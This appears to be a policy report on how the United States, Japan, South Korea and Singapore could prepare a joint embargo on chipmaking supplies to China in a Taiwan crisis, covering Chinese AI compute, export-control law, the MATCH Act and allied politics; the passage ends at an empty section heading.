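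Huawei designed its newest processors around these two stages. The 950PR handles prompts and needs no HBM, while the 950DT handles the writing and has 2.5 times the memory speed. An embargo that slowed Chinese HBM production would leave Huawei able to make the 950PR but short of the 950DT.

Demand for computing power would soon catch up with what China's existing chips can supply. AI agents, which work through long tasks with little supervision, use far more computing power than a chatbot answering a single question. Newer chips are much better at running agents. The world's capacity to run them grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. Under an embargo, China would get few of the newer chips. Chinese AI companies would probably raise prices, limit free use and steer customers towards smaller models.

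Foreign users would be less affected because many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. An American or Brazilian company could keep running a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips, although the Chinese developer would earn little from it.

### Cloud companies and electronics makers

The embargo would hit China's largest internet companies first, because they built or rented most of the overseas capacity. The biggest project in ChinaTalk's estimate is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. Tencent and Alibaba also have projects in Southeast Asia. In China, Alibaba and Baidu could rely on chips they designed themselves, but ChinaTalk's figures for these total less than 100,000 H100-equivalents.

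Smaller AI companies would probably suffer more. They rent chips from the large cloud companies, which would probably keep scarce chips for their own products. Rental prices would rise, and few of these smaller companies could afford much more. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Owners of old Nvidia chips, on the other hand, could see their hardware rise in value.

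Chinese mature chips would be good enough for appliances, televisions and cheap phones, but substitutes for the foreign processors in expensive phones and laptops would have to come from the same 7 nm lines that make AI chips. AI and phones would also compete for memory. Huawei's 950PR AI processor probably uses memory similar to the low-power kind in phones, so each one made could leave less for phone makers during a worldwide shortage. But if HBM supply limited the number of AI processors, SMIC could use the spare capacity on its 7 nm lines for phone chips.

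### Military AI

An embargo would probably affect military AI least. Little public evidence shows how many AI chips the Chinese military uses, but many of its likely applications need few. A drone that recognises vehicles runs a small, trained model on a processor far weaker than an H100. Training that model might take a few hundred older chips a few weeks. Even a programme with 10,000 H100-equivalents would use 0.4 percent of the computing power inside China in the three-year example.

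The military would also get chips first. Beijing could order cloud companies to hand over theirs, so a shortage that forced start-ups to close would barely affect weapons laboratories. Many weapons need only mature chips, which China could keep making.

Some military uses need the best models and a lot of computing power. Running thousands of AI agents to look for weaknesses in foreign computer networks is one example, and constantly sorting through satellite images and intercepted messages may be another. An embargo could limit these uses after a year or two, as foreign capabilities moved ahead of China's. It would have little effect on the weapons China used in the first months of a war over Taiwan.

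### How far behind are Chinese models?

By most measures, the best Chinese models in late 2026 were three to seven months behind the best American ones that the public could use. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the gap at 93 days on 3 December. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score on an index of general ability, which was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in early September.

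Raschka's figure grows by a day each day until another open-weight model beats Kimi's score. The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published the model's weights on 4 November. Customers had been able to use Kimi through Moonshot's own service since 23 October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the gap was about 52 days.

Other measures give longer gaps. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less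 capable" in cybersecurity than the strongest closed American models.

The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. This may be because developers tune their models to the public questions. The American companies also have stronger unreleased models, so the gap between the laboratories may be wider than any of these figures.

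These gaps are small after four years of US controls, which is fair evidence that the controls have not stopped China from building excellent models. The gaps are much weaker evidence about an embargo, because Chinese developers have stayed close behind with a great deal of foreign hardware, and nobody has seen how they would do without it. About two-thirds of the computing power in ChinaTalk's count comes from foreign chips that Chinese companies bought, smuggled or rented. Many of Huawei's own processors also contained TSMC dies and Korean memory.

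Even if China's best models stayed three months behind in quality, the country could still have too few chips to run them for everyone who wanted to use them. An embargo would probably raise prices and waiting times first and affect benchmark scores only later, because companies would keep their best chips for training.

### Does scarcity help Chinese AI?

Critics of chip controls argue that shortages have made Chinese developers more efficient and given Chinese chipmakers customers they would not otherwise have won. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) offers some support. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compressing models and running them more cheaply. Around major US policy announcements, developers also made more copies of Chinese language-model projects to work on.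 The increase was 0.143 copies per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American projects.

The study shows that these changes happened together, not that the controls caused them. Running models cheaply became more valuable everywhere after 2022, as the number of users grew. Beijing was also promoting open-source software before the controls began. Still, companies with too few chips very likely tried harder to use them well.

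There is better evidence that shortages help Chinese chipmakers win customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share of the Chinese market has "dropped to zero". Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese chips running popular models and beginning to power training. As more developers use Huawei's Ascend chips, they find faults in its software and help fix them, which is how Nvidia's software became so good. Somala thinks this could narrow the gap in practice more than Huawei's hardware plans suggest.

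Supporters of the controls reply that efficiency can't replace scale, because American companies can read the same Chinese papers and apply the methods to many more chips. If a new technique halves the computing power needed to run a model, a company with ten times the hardware can still serve ten times as many users. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that 3 million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A cut-off would withhold computing power on that scale.

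Huawei also has more customers than it can supply. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that controls on chipmaking machines limit Huawei's production, and that Beijing will create demand for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells. Huawei's rising prices fit this view. An embargo would bring Huawei more customers, but it would not increase the company's supply of HBM in the short run.

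Over time, the loss of imports might persuade Beijing to spend even more on memory. CXMT already has money to invest because the worldwide memory shortage has sharply increased its profits, according to *CXMT cashes in on the DRAM shortage* (Wang, 2026). In Somala's most optimistic case, Chinese companies devote 600,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2030, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year. That is at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, but at most 18 percent of what he expects Nvidia to make in 2028. Equipping all those memory lines would take China much longer without Japanese machines.

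## What would the four governments have to agree in advance?

The four governments would have to agree on what would trigger the embargo, what it would cover and how each country would put it into force under its own laws, which differ a great deal. The United States could ban most of the trade within days, including repair work and many goods made abroad. Japan, South Korea and Singapore can restrict goods they put on a list, but they have much less power over repairs and over sales by their companies' foreign subsidiaries.

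### Four kinds of legal control

An export control can apply to an item, a user, a use or a service. Suppose a company wants to sell an etching machine to a fab in Shanghai. Under an item control, it needs a licence because that type of machine is on a government list. Under a user control, it needs one because the buyer is on a list, even if the machine isn't. Under a use control, it might need a licence even for an ordinary vacuum pump if it knew the buyer would use the pump to help make 7 nm chips. A service control covers the engineer who flies out to repair the machine.

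An embargo would need four kinds of control: lists of restricted items, blacklists of buyers, end-use controls and service controls. Officials can't list every useful part in advance, and a blacklisted buyer can set up a front company. End-use controls apply only when the exporter knows, or should know, what the customer is doing. Without service controls, experts would keep repairing the machines China already has.

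The table compares the four countries' powers. The entries for the United States, Japan and South Korea follow CSIS's March 2025 survey, and those for Singapore follow its Strategic Goods (Control) Act.

| | Item | User | Use | Services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes, and can single out China | Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction, military uses and advanced chip production | Americans need a licence to support advanced chip production in China |
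| Japan | Yes, including items outside international lists | List limited to weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only |
| South Korea | Yes, including items outside international lists | Yes, but narrower than the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction and military uses | Weapons of mass destruction only, plus a separate law on industrial secrets |
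| Singapore | Yes, including goods in transit | No public equivalent of the Entity List | Weapons of mass destruction | Technology transfers and brokering, but not repairs as such |

Item controls are the easiest part to match. Japan used a foreign trade law from 1949 to restrict 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023. But governments that control the same items can still decide licence applications differently. American officials generally presume they will refuse a licence for controlled chips going to China, while Japan reportedly did not plan to apply that presumption to its 23 items. The four governments would therefore have to agree to refuse licences as well as to require them.

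The largest gap is in controls on services. Since October 2022, American citizens and companies have needed a licence to help China make advanced chips, even when they use no American goods. The United States justified this by arguing that such chips could help in developing weapons of mass destruction. Japan and South Korea also control services connected with those weapons, but they don't count help with chipmaking among them. In principle they could close part of the gap by adopting the American interpretation, which might be quicker than passing a new law. South Korea could also apply its law on industrial secrets, which it has often used to stop companies from transferring technology to China.

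Foreign subsidiaries are a second weakness. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites, Japanese companies responded by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries, where Japanese export law didn't apply. The same could happen in an embargo if a Japanese chemical company had a plant in Malaysia or Germany.

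Singapore's law is most useful at the port, because officials can stop listed goods that are only passing through. The government can also single out a country, as it did in 2022 when it banned exports of listed electronics and computers to Russia without waiting for a United Nations order.

Some of these powers have changed since CSIS compared them. In June 2025 Taiwan put Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers, which no American ally had publicly done when CSIS wrote. In October 2025 Japan tightened its controls on unlisted goods that might be used in conventional weapons.

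Until September 2025, a company on the US Entity List could avoid the list's licence requirements by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. A new affiliates rule then applied the same requirements to any company at least half owned by listed firms, individually or together. Six weeks later Washington suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless the Commerce Department extended it. An embargo on all of China would make the rule unnecessary for buyers inside the country, but officials would still need something like it for Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. The truce also gives the other three governments a reason to ask Washington to promise not to bargain away its part of the embargo without them.

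### When Washington can act without its allies

The foreign direct product rule lets the United States control some goods that never enter the country. Suppose a Japanese company builds an advanced etching machine in Japan and sells it to a Chinese fab. Under the version of the rule adopted in December 2024, the company's lawyers would work through four questions.

1. Is this type of machine on the relevant American list? An advanced etching machine probably is.
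2. Does it have a link to American technology? The machine contains a control chip that a Taiwanese foundry made with American equipment. That is enough, because the rule treats such a chip as American. CSIS concludes that this definition covers effectively every chip in the world, so almost any modern machine would qualify.
3. Is it going to a restricted destination? China is one, so the machine falls under American law.
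4. Is the exporting country exempt? Japan is, so the company doesn't need an American licence under this part of the rule, and the Japanese government decides.

If the same machine came from South Korea, the answer to the last question would be no, and the company would need permission from the US government.

The United States could therefore block exports of the Japanese machine to China by ending Japan's exemption. Neither the Japanese government nor Congress would have to approve. A Japanese company that ignored the new rule could face fines and lose access to American parts and software. Most toolmakers also want to keep selling to fabs in Arizona and Texas, so they would probably obey.

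This power has limits, which matter most for the goods where Japan is strongest. The December 2024 rule covers machines, so it wouldn't stop a shipment of Japanese photoresist. Washington would need a separate rule for chemicals, and would have to find that the company used some American technology to make them. The rule on American citizens also doesn't apply to a Japanese engineer who repairs a Japanese machine with Japanese parts. Even for machines, US officials would rely on Tokyo for customs records and factory inspections.

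Washington would lose some of that help if it acted alone. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said in early December that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Foreign toolmakers would also have more reason to remove American parts from their machines, although they would struggle to find chips made without American equipment. And during a war over Taiwan, the United States would need Japan's permission to use its bases, which matters far more than stopping a few shipments of etching machines. Washington would therefore have good reason to use the rule against individual companies that broke the embargo, and to avoid using it against a government that was still undecided.

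### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act would set a timetable for using this power. One of its sponsors, Senator Pete Ricketts, calls the current controls "a patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China evades with front companies, and complains that American toolmakers face stricter rules than their foreign rivals (Senator Ricketts's office, 2026). The version Congress received in April would have covered five Chinese chip companies as a whole (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC). Its sponsors wanted to stop them from buying a machine for an old plant and moving it to an advanced one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology*.

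The sponsors narrowed the bill after objections from allies and American companies. It kept a China-wide ban or licence requirement on ASML's immersion lithography machines, according to Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a rewrite from late April, would give US agencies 90 days after the act becomes law to draw up lists of chokepoint machines and of the Chinese fabs that make advanced chips. The agencies would also have to consider components, such as DUV light sources, optics, lasers and the electrostatic chucks that hold a wafer in place. Meanwhile, diplomats would ask allied suppliers to adopt matching controls.

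After 240 days, the agencies would tell Congress which allies had not complied. The Commerce Department would then have to extend American controls to those countries' exports. It could end their exemptions, claim authority over their machines directly, or restrict what their toolmakers do with American components. It would also have to require licences for servicing machines in China's advanced fabs, closing the gap that lets Japanese and Dutch engineers work there.

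An ally could free its companies from the American controls by adopting equivalent ones. If it later weakened them, Washington would have 60 days to reimpose its own controls. The act would expire after five years. If the president signed this version on 31 December 2026, the allies' deadline would fall on 28 August 2027, or 27 October if the Commerce Department used its one permitted extension.

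The MATCH Act is close to passing but is not yet law. On 8 December IO+ reported that Senator Ruben Gallego thought it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027. The Dutch trade minister was about to fly to Washington to argue against it. That evening, negotiators released a defence bill that included the act and two bills on AI chips. Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), which relies on the South China Morning Post, says the House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill the next day, before final votes in both chambers. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) says Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The act's December wording may differ from the April version.

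The act would give a preplanned embargo a ready list of machines and a legal basis for stopping repairs. But its controls would apply in peacetime, whatever China did to Taiwan, and would cover less than an embargo. Under the April text, only chokepoint machines would face controls across all of China. The act would restrict other goods within reach of American law, which could include photoresist and design software, only if they were going to the listed advanced fabs. The act could also make an embargo harder to lift. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that a president can change today's chip controls at will, while the act would fix controls on machines in law. A president who wanted to restore China's supply of machines in return for a withdrawal from Taiwan might then need Congress's approval.

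### The first days

If Chinese coast guard ships began turning back cargo ships bound for Taiwan, the four governments would first have to decide whether this triggered the embargo. They could make that decision easier by defining the trigger in advance in terms that anyone can check, such as the number of ships turned back or the number of days a port stays closed. A majority vote would not help much, because no government can issue another's export orders.

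A two-stage trigger might work better. Any serious interference with shipping would lead to a 30-day freeze on deliveries, and the full embargo would follow only if all four governments confirmed it. Ministers would probably find a freeze easier to accept, since it would end automatically. It would also stop Chinese buyers from rushing through orders while the governments argued. But China could stop its blockade on day 29, wait for deliveries to resume, and start again.

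The four governments' embargo orders would need a common list of items, which officials would have to translate beforehand into each country's product codes and technical limits. If American rules covered etching machines above one level of precision and Japanese rules started at a slightly higher level, Chinese buyers would order Japanese machines with precision between the two. The governments would need to update the list regularly as Chinese companies learned to make some items and toolmakers released new ones. They would also need identically worded exceptions, for example for chips in medical equipment.

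The four governments would have to agree on how to treat goods already on their way to China. New export rules often let a shipment continue if it left before they took effect. Under such a rule, several weeks' worth of machines and chemicals could reach China after the embargo was triggered. The governments could instead order exporters to recall anything that had not reached a Chinese port. An exporter can usually do this only while it still owns the goods or controls the shipping documents, so companies would need to write a right of recall into their contracts now. Singapore could help by stopping listed goods on ships that called there.

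The governments would also have to decide what to do about foreign-owned fabs in China, above all the memory plants of Samsung and SK hynix. They have three main choices:

- They could keep supplying these fabs, but Chinese officials might seize the chemicals and spare parts for Chinese companies.
- They could cut the fabs off at once. That would be simplest to enforce, but it would ruin unfinished wafers and punish South Korean owners along with China.
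- They could allow a short wind-down, with just enough supplies to finish the wafers already in production. Companies could use the time to bring home staff and remove sensitive data.

A wind-down seems the most realistic option, provided that the fabs hold small stocks when it starts. Washington already has some control over this. The two companies had standing permission to bring American machines into their Chinese fabs until the end of 2025, but Washington has reportedly replaced it with approvals for a year at a time.

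Servicing staff would need instructions within hours of the embargo starting. Some American, Japanese and South Korean engineers would be inside Chinese fabs at the time, and China might stop them from leaving. Withdrawing them early would warn China that an embargo was coming. As a compromise, companies could keep fewer engineers in China in normal times and give more help remotely, since they can cut off remote access immediately. Japan would also need a legal basis for ordering its engineers to stop work. Until it has one, it could ask toolmakers to withdraw staff voluntarily, but a company that agreed might breach its service contracts.

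The governments would need to settle compensation in advance, partly because a company that expects to bear the whole loss will lobby against the embargo or look for ways around it. They could pay for machines that a company had already built for Chinese customers, which officials can value from signed contracts. Promising to replace all future sales to China would cost far more and lead to long arguments about what those sales would have been. Each government would probably have to pay its own companies, since the US government could not promise money to Japanese toolmakers unless Congress provided it.

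The four governments would have to start enforcement on the same day. A ban on sales to all of China is simpler to enforce than a list of banned companies. For years, Washington blocked chip sales to the Chinese military but allowed them to commercial buyers, and shell companies passed the chips on. That was one reason for the China-wide rules of 2022. Under a China-wide ban, smugglers would turn to third countries. The four governments could share customs data and the serial numbers of machines, so that they would all know if a machine shipped from Japan to Malaysia disappeared. The Chip Security Act, one of the other bills in the defence package, would require companies to track their AI chips abroad, according to a July news report posted by Senator Banks's office (2026).

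### If one supplier starts late

If one government acts three months late, the embargo can lose much of its early effect. Suppose the United States, South Korea and Singapore stop deliveries on the first day, but Japan needs 90 days to pass its orders. Japan sold China $14.3 billion of chipmaking machines in 2024, or about $1.2 billion a month. At that rate, another $3.6 billion worth would reach China before the Japanese embargo began.

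Chinese buyers would also rush to import equipment during the delay. In 2023, Japan and the Netherlands announced new controls months before enforcing them. China's equipment imports in June and July reached $5 billion, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to Financial Times figures cited by CSIS. A similar increase would raise Japan's deliveries during the delay to about $6.2 billion. That figure is probably too high for a sudden crisis, because toolmakers take months to build a machine and could speed up only those nearly finished.

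Photoresist would be easier to stockpile quickly. Chinese fabs could use the 90 days to buy fresh resist that would last up to another six months. They might then run out nine months after the trigger instead of six, giving Chinese chemical companies 50% more time to develop a replacement.

The delay would also put pressure on the governments that had acted. American and Japanese companies compete to sell etching and deposition machines, so a Chinese fab that lost its American supplier would turn to Tokyo Electron. American toolmakers would complain that they were losing customers to an ally's companies, and some members of Congress would want to use the foreign direct product rule to force Japan to act.

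A late start in Singapore would do less damage. American law already covers much of the equipment that American companies build there, so the main risk would be goods from other countries passing through the port.

### Where could they agree on it?

No existing forum commits its members to a joint embargo. The Wassenaar Arrangement has the most detailed control lists, and the United States, Japan and South Korea are members. Singapore isn't, but its own list largely follows Wassenaar's. Members agree to control the listed items, but each government makes its own licensing decisions. Items can usually be added only once a year, and every member must consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. The founding document also rules out measures aimed at any particular state. The four governments could still use Wassenaar's technical definitions to write the embargo's list, since they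 already use many of them. Some Wassenaar members have informally coordinated controls without Russia, an approach known as "Wassenaar minus one", but this too depends on each government's own laws.

Pax Silica has a more suitable membership. This American-led partnership on AI supply chains began in Washington in December 2025, and all four governments signed its declaration. They agreed to cooperate on supplies of minerals, energy and chips, and to protect sensitive technology from "countries of concern". The declaration is a political statement with no list of controlled goods, no trigger and no duty to refuse an export. Its meetings would give officials from the four countries a reason to see one another regularly, and the officials could negotiate an embargo privately on the sidelines. The wider membership could be a problem, though, because a plan that a dozen governments discuss is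 unlikely to stay secret.

At Camp David in August 2023, the leaders of the United States, Japan and South Korea also made a "Commitment to Consult" one another quickly about regional threats that affect their shared interests. A blockade of Taiwan would surely qualify. However, the commitment only commits them to talk, it creates no duties under international law, and Singapore isn't part of it.

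The four governments would therefore probably have to write a separate agreement. It might follow the 2023 arrangement on chipmaking equipment between the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, which never published a joint text and each put controls into force under their own laws. The four governments could announce publicly that an attack on Taiwan would end China's chip supply, but keep their item lists and draft orders secret. Officials could rehearse the plan once a year to check that the lists still matched and that every minister had the legal power to sign the orders.

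## Would Japan and South Korea take part?

Japan and South Korea would probably both join the embargo if American forces were fighting China over Taiwan. If China imposed a blockade or quarantine without fighting, Japan might take weeks to decide, and South Korea would probably do little more than American law required. Neither government has publicly committed to cutting off China's chip supplies in a crisis. Japan has stronger reasons to join, and it supplies more of what China can't replace. South Korea has more to lose, because its two big memory companies make a large share of their chips in China.

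### Japan's sales to China

Japan's five largest toolmakers earned ¥1.47 trillion in China in the year to March 2026, which is less than 0.25% of Japan's GDP. The national economy could absorb the loss of that business, but the companies would be badly hurt. Tokyo Electron, the largest of them, made about two-fifths of its sales in China in the year to March 2025.

Japan would lose much less by withholding photoresist. The world market for chip photoresist is worth only a few billion dollars a year, and China buys only part of it. Photoresist is therefore among the cheapest items for Japan to withhold, even though its loss would be one of the most harmful to China. The Japanese government also has some influence over the producers, since a state-backed fund bought JSR, one of the largest, in 2024.

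However, toolmakers and chemical companies are only a small part of Japanese business in China. Carmakers, electronics companies and retailers would also be at risk if China retaliated, and they would press the government to stay out of the embargo.

### Why Taiwan matters to Japan

Taiwan is about 120 kilometres from the Japanese island of Yonaguni, and Japan moves more than 99 percent of its imports and exports by sea, as Johnson and Yoshida note in *Few signs of thaw in Japan-China relations* (2026). If China controlled Taiwan, its navy could threaten some of Japan's sea routes more easily. In a war over Taiwan, the United States would probably fight from its bases in Japan, which would give China a reason to attack them.

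On 7 November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told parliament that a Chinese naval blockade of Taiwan could, in the worst case, be a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan. Under Japanese law, that finding would let the government send its forces to help an ally under attack. No sitting prime minister had previously named a specific Taiwan scenario that could qualify.

Takaichi did not mention chips or promise to act. Still, a government that thinks a blockade might justify military force could hardly call the blockade too minor to justify an export ban.

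### A year of Chinese pressure

China demanded that Takaichi retract her remarks, and she refused. It then warned its citizens not to visit Japan, banned Japanese seafood again and began to slow shipments of some minerals. In January 2026 it restricted exports to Japan of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. The announcement did not specify the goods, according to *Japan decries Chinese export restrictions that could cripple defenses* (Chavez, 2026). China also banned dual-use exports to a list of Japanese companies.

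The mineral restrictions have been severe. Japan received 18 tonnes of Chinese yttrium oxide in the first nine months of 2026, down from 887 tonnes a year earlier. Toolmakers use it to coat the insides of etching chambers, so a long shortage could affect the machines that an embargo would withhold from China. Shipments of dysprosium and terbium oxide, which go into strong magnets, have almost stopped. Tungsten supplies have also fallen, according to The Straits Times' *Xi pressures Takaichi by throttling key China mineral exports to Japan* (2026). Japan has responded by recycling more and joining a G7 pledge to rely less on any single country for rare earths by 2030.

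The pressure has not visibly hurt Takaichi at the polls. She won a landslide election in February 2026, according to ChinaFile's *Is There An Off-Ramp for China and Japan?* (2026). Nor has it driven many Japanese companies out of China. In an October survey by the consulting firm PwC Japan, 49 percent of companies planned to maintain their operations in China, up from 39 percent a year earlier. The share considering moving production or procurement elsewhere fell from 26 to 23 percent. An analyst at Japan's trade promotion agency told Johnson and Yoshida that companies that left would lose customers to foreign rivals.

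This experience could make Japan either more or less willing to join an embargo. China has already used several of its measures against Japan, so threatening them again would have less effect. But the Japanese government has now seen how China retaliates over a few remarks in parliament, and it could expect far harsher retaliation if it stopped supplying photoresist.

Japan and China may also want to end their dispute. In October 2026, experts told CNA that the two governments seemed to be testing whether they could repair relations (*Decoding Japan PM Takaichi's 'important neighbour' message to China*, 2026). In September, President Trump had urged Xi Jinping to lift China's export restrictions, according to Japan Today's *Trump urged Xi to mend ties with Japan, lift export controls*, which cites the South China Morning Post. If China lifted them, it could threaten to impose them again in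 a later crisis.

### RAND's study of pre-emptive sanctions

The most relevant study of Japan's likely choice came out the day before Takaichi spoke. In *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency*, Shatz, Hafner and colleagues (2025) at the American research organisation RAND considered a scenario in which governments saw a strong likelihood of a Chinese blockade or invasion of Taiwan within three to six months. They examined which economic measures the United States, Japan, Australia and the United Kingdom might take to prevent it, and how these might affect China and the world economy. They did not cover South Korea.

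They concluded that the United States might impose sanctions before an attack, but that its allies were "highly unlikely" to join without strong American pressure and leadership.

| Country | RAND's expectation before an attack |
|---|---|
| United States | Might impose sanctions, but uncertain |
| Japan | Could act fairly quickly, but would find the political decision difficult |
| Australia | Would try other measures first, and act only if it saw a threat to its existence or a grave, irreversible threat to its security |
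| United Kingdom | Position unclear; could impose severe penalties if its allies agreed and pressed it to |

Japan's government would weigh whether sanctions would work, how China would retaliate, and whether Japanese people and property in China would be safe. Roughly 100,000 Japanese citizens live there. Preparations such as plans to bring them home could reduce the risk, but starting an evacuation would reveal what the government expected to happen.

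These findings are expert judgements about an imagined crisis, not predictions from data. Japan would also find it harder to act in that crisis than under a preplanned embargo. In RAND's scenario, Japan has to decide whether to punish China for something it hasn't yet done, based on intelligence that might be wrong. Under a preplanned embargo, Japan would act only after China had blockaded or attacked Taiwan. The government could defend that decision to voters more easily, but it would still have to worry about its citizens and about retaliation.

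In a RAND study, Shatz and colleagues recommend that the United States prepare its measures before a crisis, consider announcing that the plans exist, and have both rewards and penalties ready for allies. According to the Taipei Times, they also recommend sanctions on major Chinese banks and export controls on goods that China would need to occupy Taiwan. Leading-generation chips would fit that description only loosely, since most weapons use older ones.

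### South Korea's factories in China

Samsung makes NAND, the main type of flash memory, in the Chinese city of Xi'an. SK hynix makes DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, in Wuxi, and NAND in Dalian.

Samsung and SK hynix don't publish their output by factory, so these figures are outside estimates. Samsung makes roughly 35 to 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, according to *U.S. Pulls Chip-Tool Waivers for Samsung and SK Hynix in China*, from the news aggregator Particle.news. Analysts estimated in 2023 that SK hynix made about 40 percent of its DRAM in Wuxi and about 20 percent of its NAND in Dalian. The shares may be lower now, because both companies have been expanding in South Korea.

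The United States has power over the two companies because these factories need American machines. Memory makers compete mainly on price and cut costs by regularly moving to newer processes. Each new generation of NAND, for example, has more layers of memory cells and needs better machines. A factory that can't upgrade keeps making older chips at the same cost while its rivals' costs fall. An industry expert made this point about the Chinese plants in *美, 中 공장 규제·현지 투자 압박⋯삼성·SK 깊어지는 고민* (권, 2026), a report by the South Korean news site iNews24.

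China's power over the companies is more direct. The buildings, machines and most of the workers are on its territory, so officials could delay permits, block shipments or take over the plants. Chinese companies are also important customers.

China may soon gain influence over South Korean chipmakers' technology as well. A draft Chinese rule would require a licence to export a method of bonding wafers together to make NAND, according to Downing (2026), in *China's draft export rule threatens Samsung and SK hynix's reported patent licensing*. Samsung and SK hynix have reportedly made deals to license patents from China's YMTC, and the rule could let Beijing block those deals.

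### From blanket permission to yearly licences

When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it gave Samsung and SK hynix a temporary waiver for their Chinese plants. In 2023 it replaced the waiver with "validated end-user" status, which let suppliers send approved American goods to those plants under one general permission with no expiry date.

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told the companies that he wanted to cancel these permissions, according to OODA Loop's *U.S. Prepares Action Targeting Allies' Chip Plants in China*. The Commerce Department cancelled them on 29 August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) called the arrangement a "Biden-era loophole" and noted that no American-owned fab in China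 had the same privilege. The bureau intended to license what the plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand or upgrade them.

The rule took effect on 31 December 2025. It named Samsung's and SK hynix's Chinese subsidiaries and Intel Semiconductor (Dalian), whose factory SK hynix had agreed to buy in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated in *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) that the rule would lead to 1,000 more licence applications a year. Washington then reduced the paperwork by granting Samsung and SK hynix annual licences for 2026, according to The Standard's *US approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

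| Period | American terms | Effect on the Chinese plants |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to 2023 | Temporary waiver | Could keep receiving certain controlled equipment |
| 2023 to 2025 | Validated end-user status, with no expiry date | Could receive most American goods without individual licences |
| 2026 | Annual licences with quantity limits | Can keep running, but not upgrade or expand |
| 2027 | No licences reported by 9 December 2026 | Uncertain |

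SK hynix soon tested the ban on expansion. It wanted to install American machines in an empty cleanroom at Dalian and use the profits to help pay for two NAND plants in New York. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, would build the plants for about $45 billion. The company argued that filling an existing room was not really an expansion (Nam, *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*, 2026). Solidigm's executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, but Kessler would not change his position, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026).

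On 4 December 2026, sources said that Solidigm had dropped the New York project. The licences had still not arrived, though one source also blamed falling demand for NAND (The Korea Times, *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say*, 2026).

Congress has been more lenient than Kessler. The December text of the MATCH Act exempts existing fabs in China if their owners are based outside China and other "countries of concern", 권 reports. *美, 對中 반도체 규제 강화...삼성·SK 中공장은 예외* (홍, 2026) also describes this exemption. The exemption covers only the act's new controls, so Samsung and SK hynix would still need their annual licences.

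The yearly system could both help and hinder a future embargo. The United States could stop American machines from reaching the Korean plants just by letting the licences lapse. The ban on upgrades should also make the plants less valuable over time, so South Korea would have less to lose by joining. But the policy has caused resentment, which China is trying to exploit. MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, called the 2025 cancellation selfish. *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) reports that the state-run Global Times urged South Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure after the Dalian dispute became public. Lee argues that Washington is placing heavy costs on the companies whose investment and help it wants.

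### North Korea and politics in Seoul

In a Taiwan crisis, South Korea would have to consider North Korea first. The North might attack while American forces were busy, or China might encourage it to make threats. South Korean leaders would therefore want to avoid provoking China. They would also want to keep American protection, which would be hard if they refused Washington's requests during a war.

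South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, has tried to keep good relations with both the United States and China since he took office in June 2025. When Time magazine asked him before his election whether he would help Taiwan if China attacked, he said he would think about the answer when aliens were about to invade the Earth. In November 2025 he and Trump issued a joint statement that stressed peace in the Taiwan Strait and opposed unilateral changes to the status quo. That is normal language for an American ally and doesn't commit South Korea to any economic measure.

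### The Atlantic Council and Rhodium study

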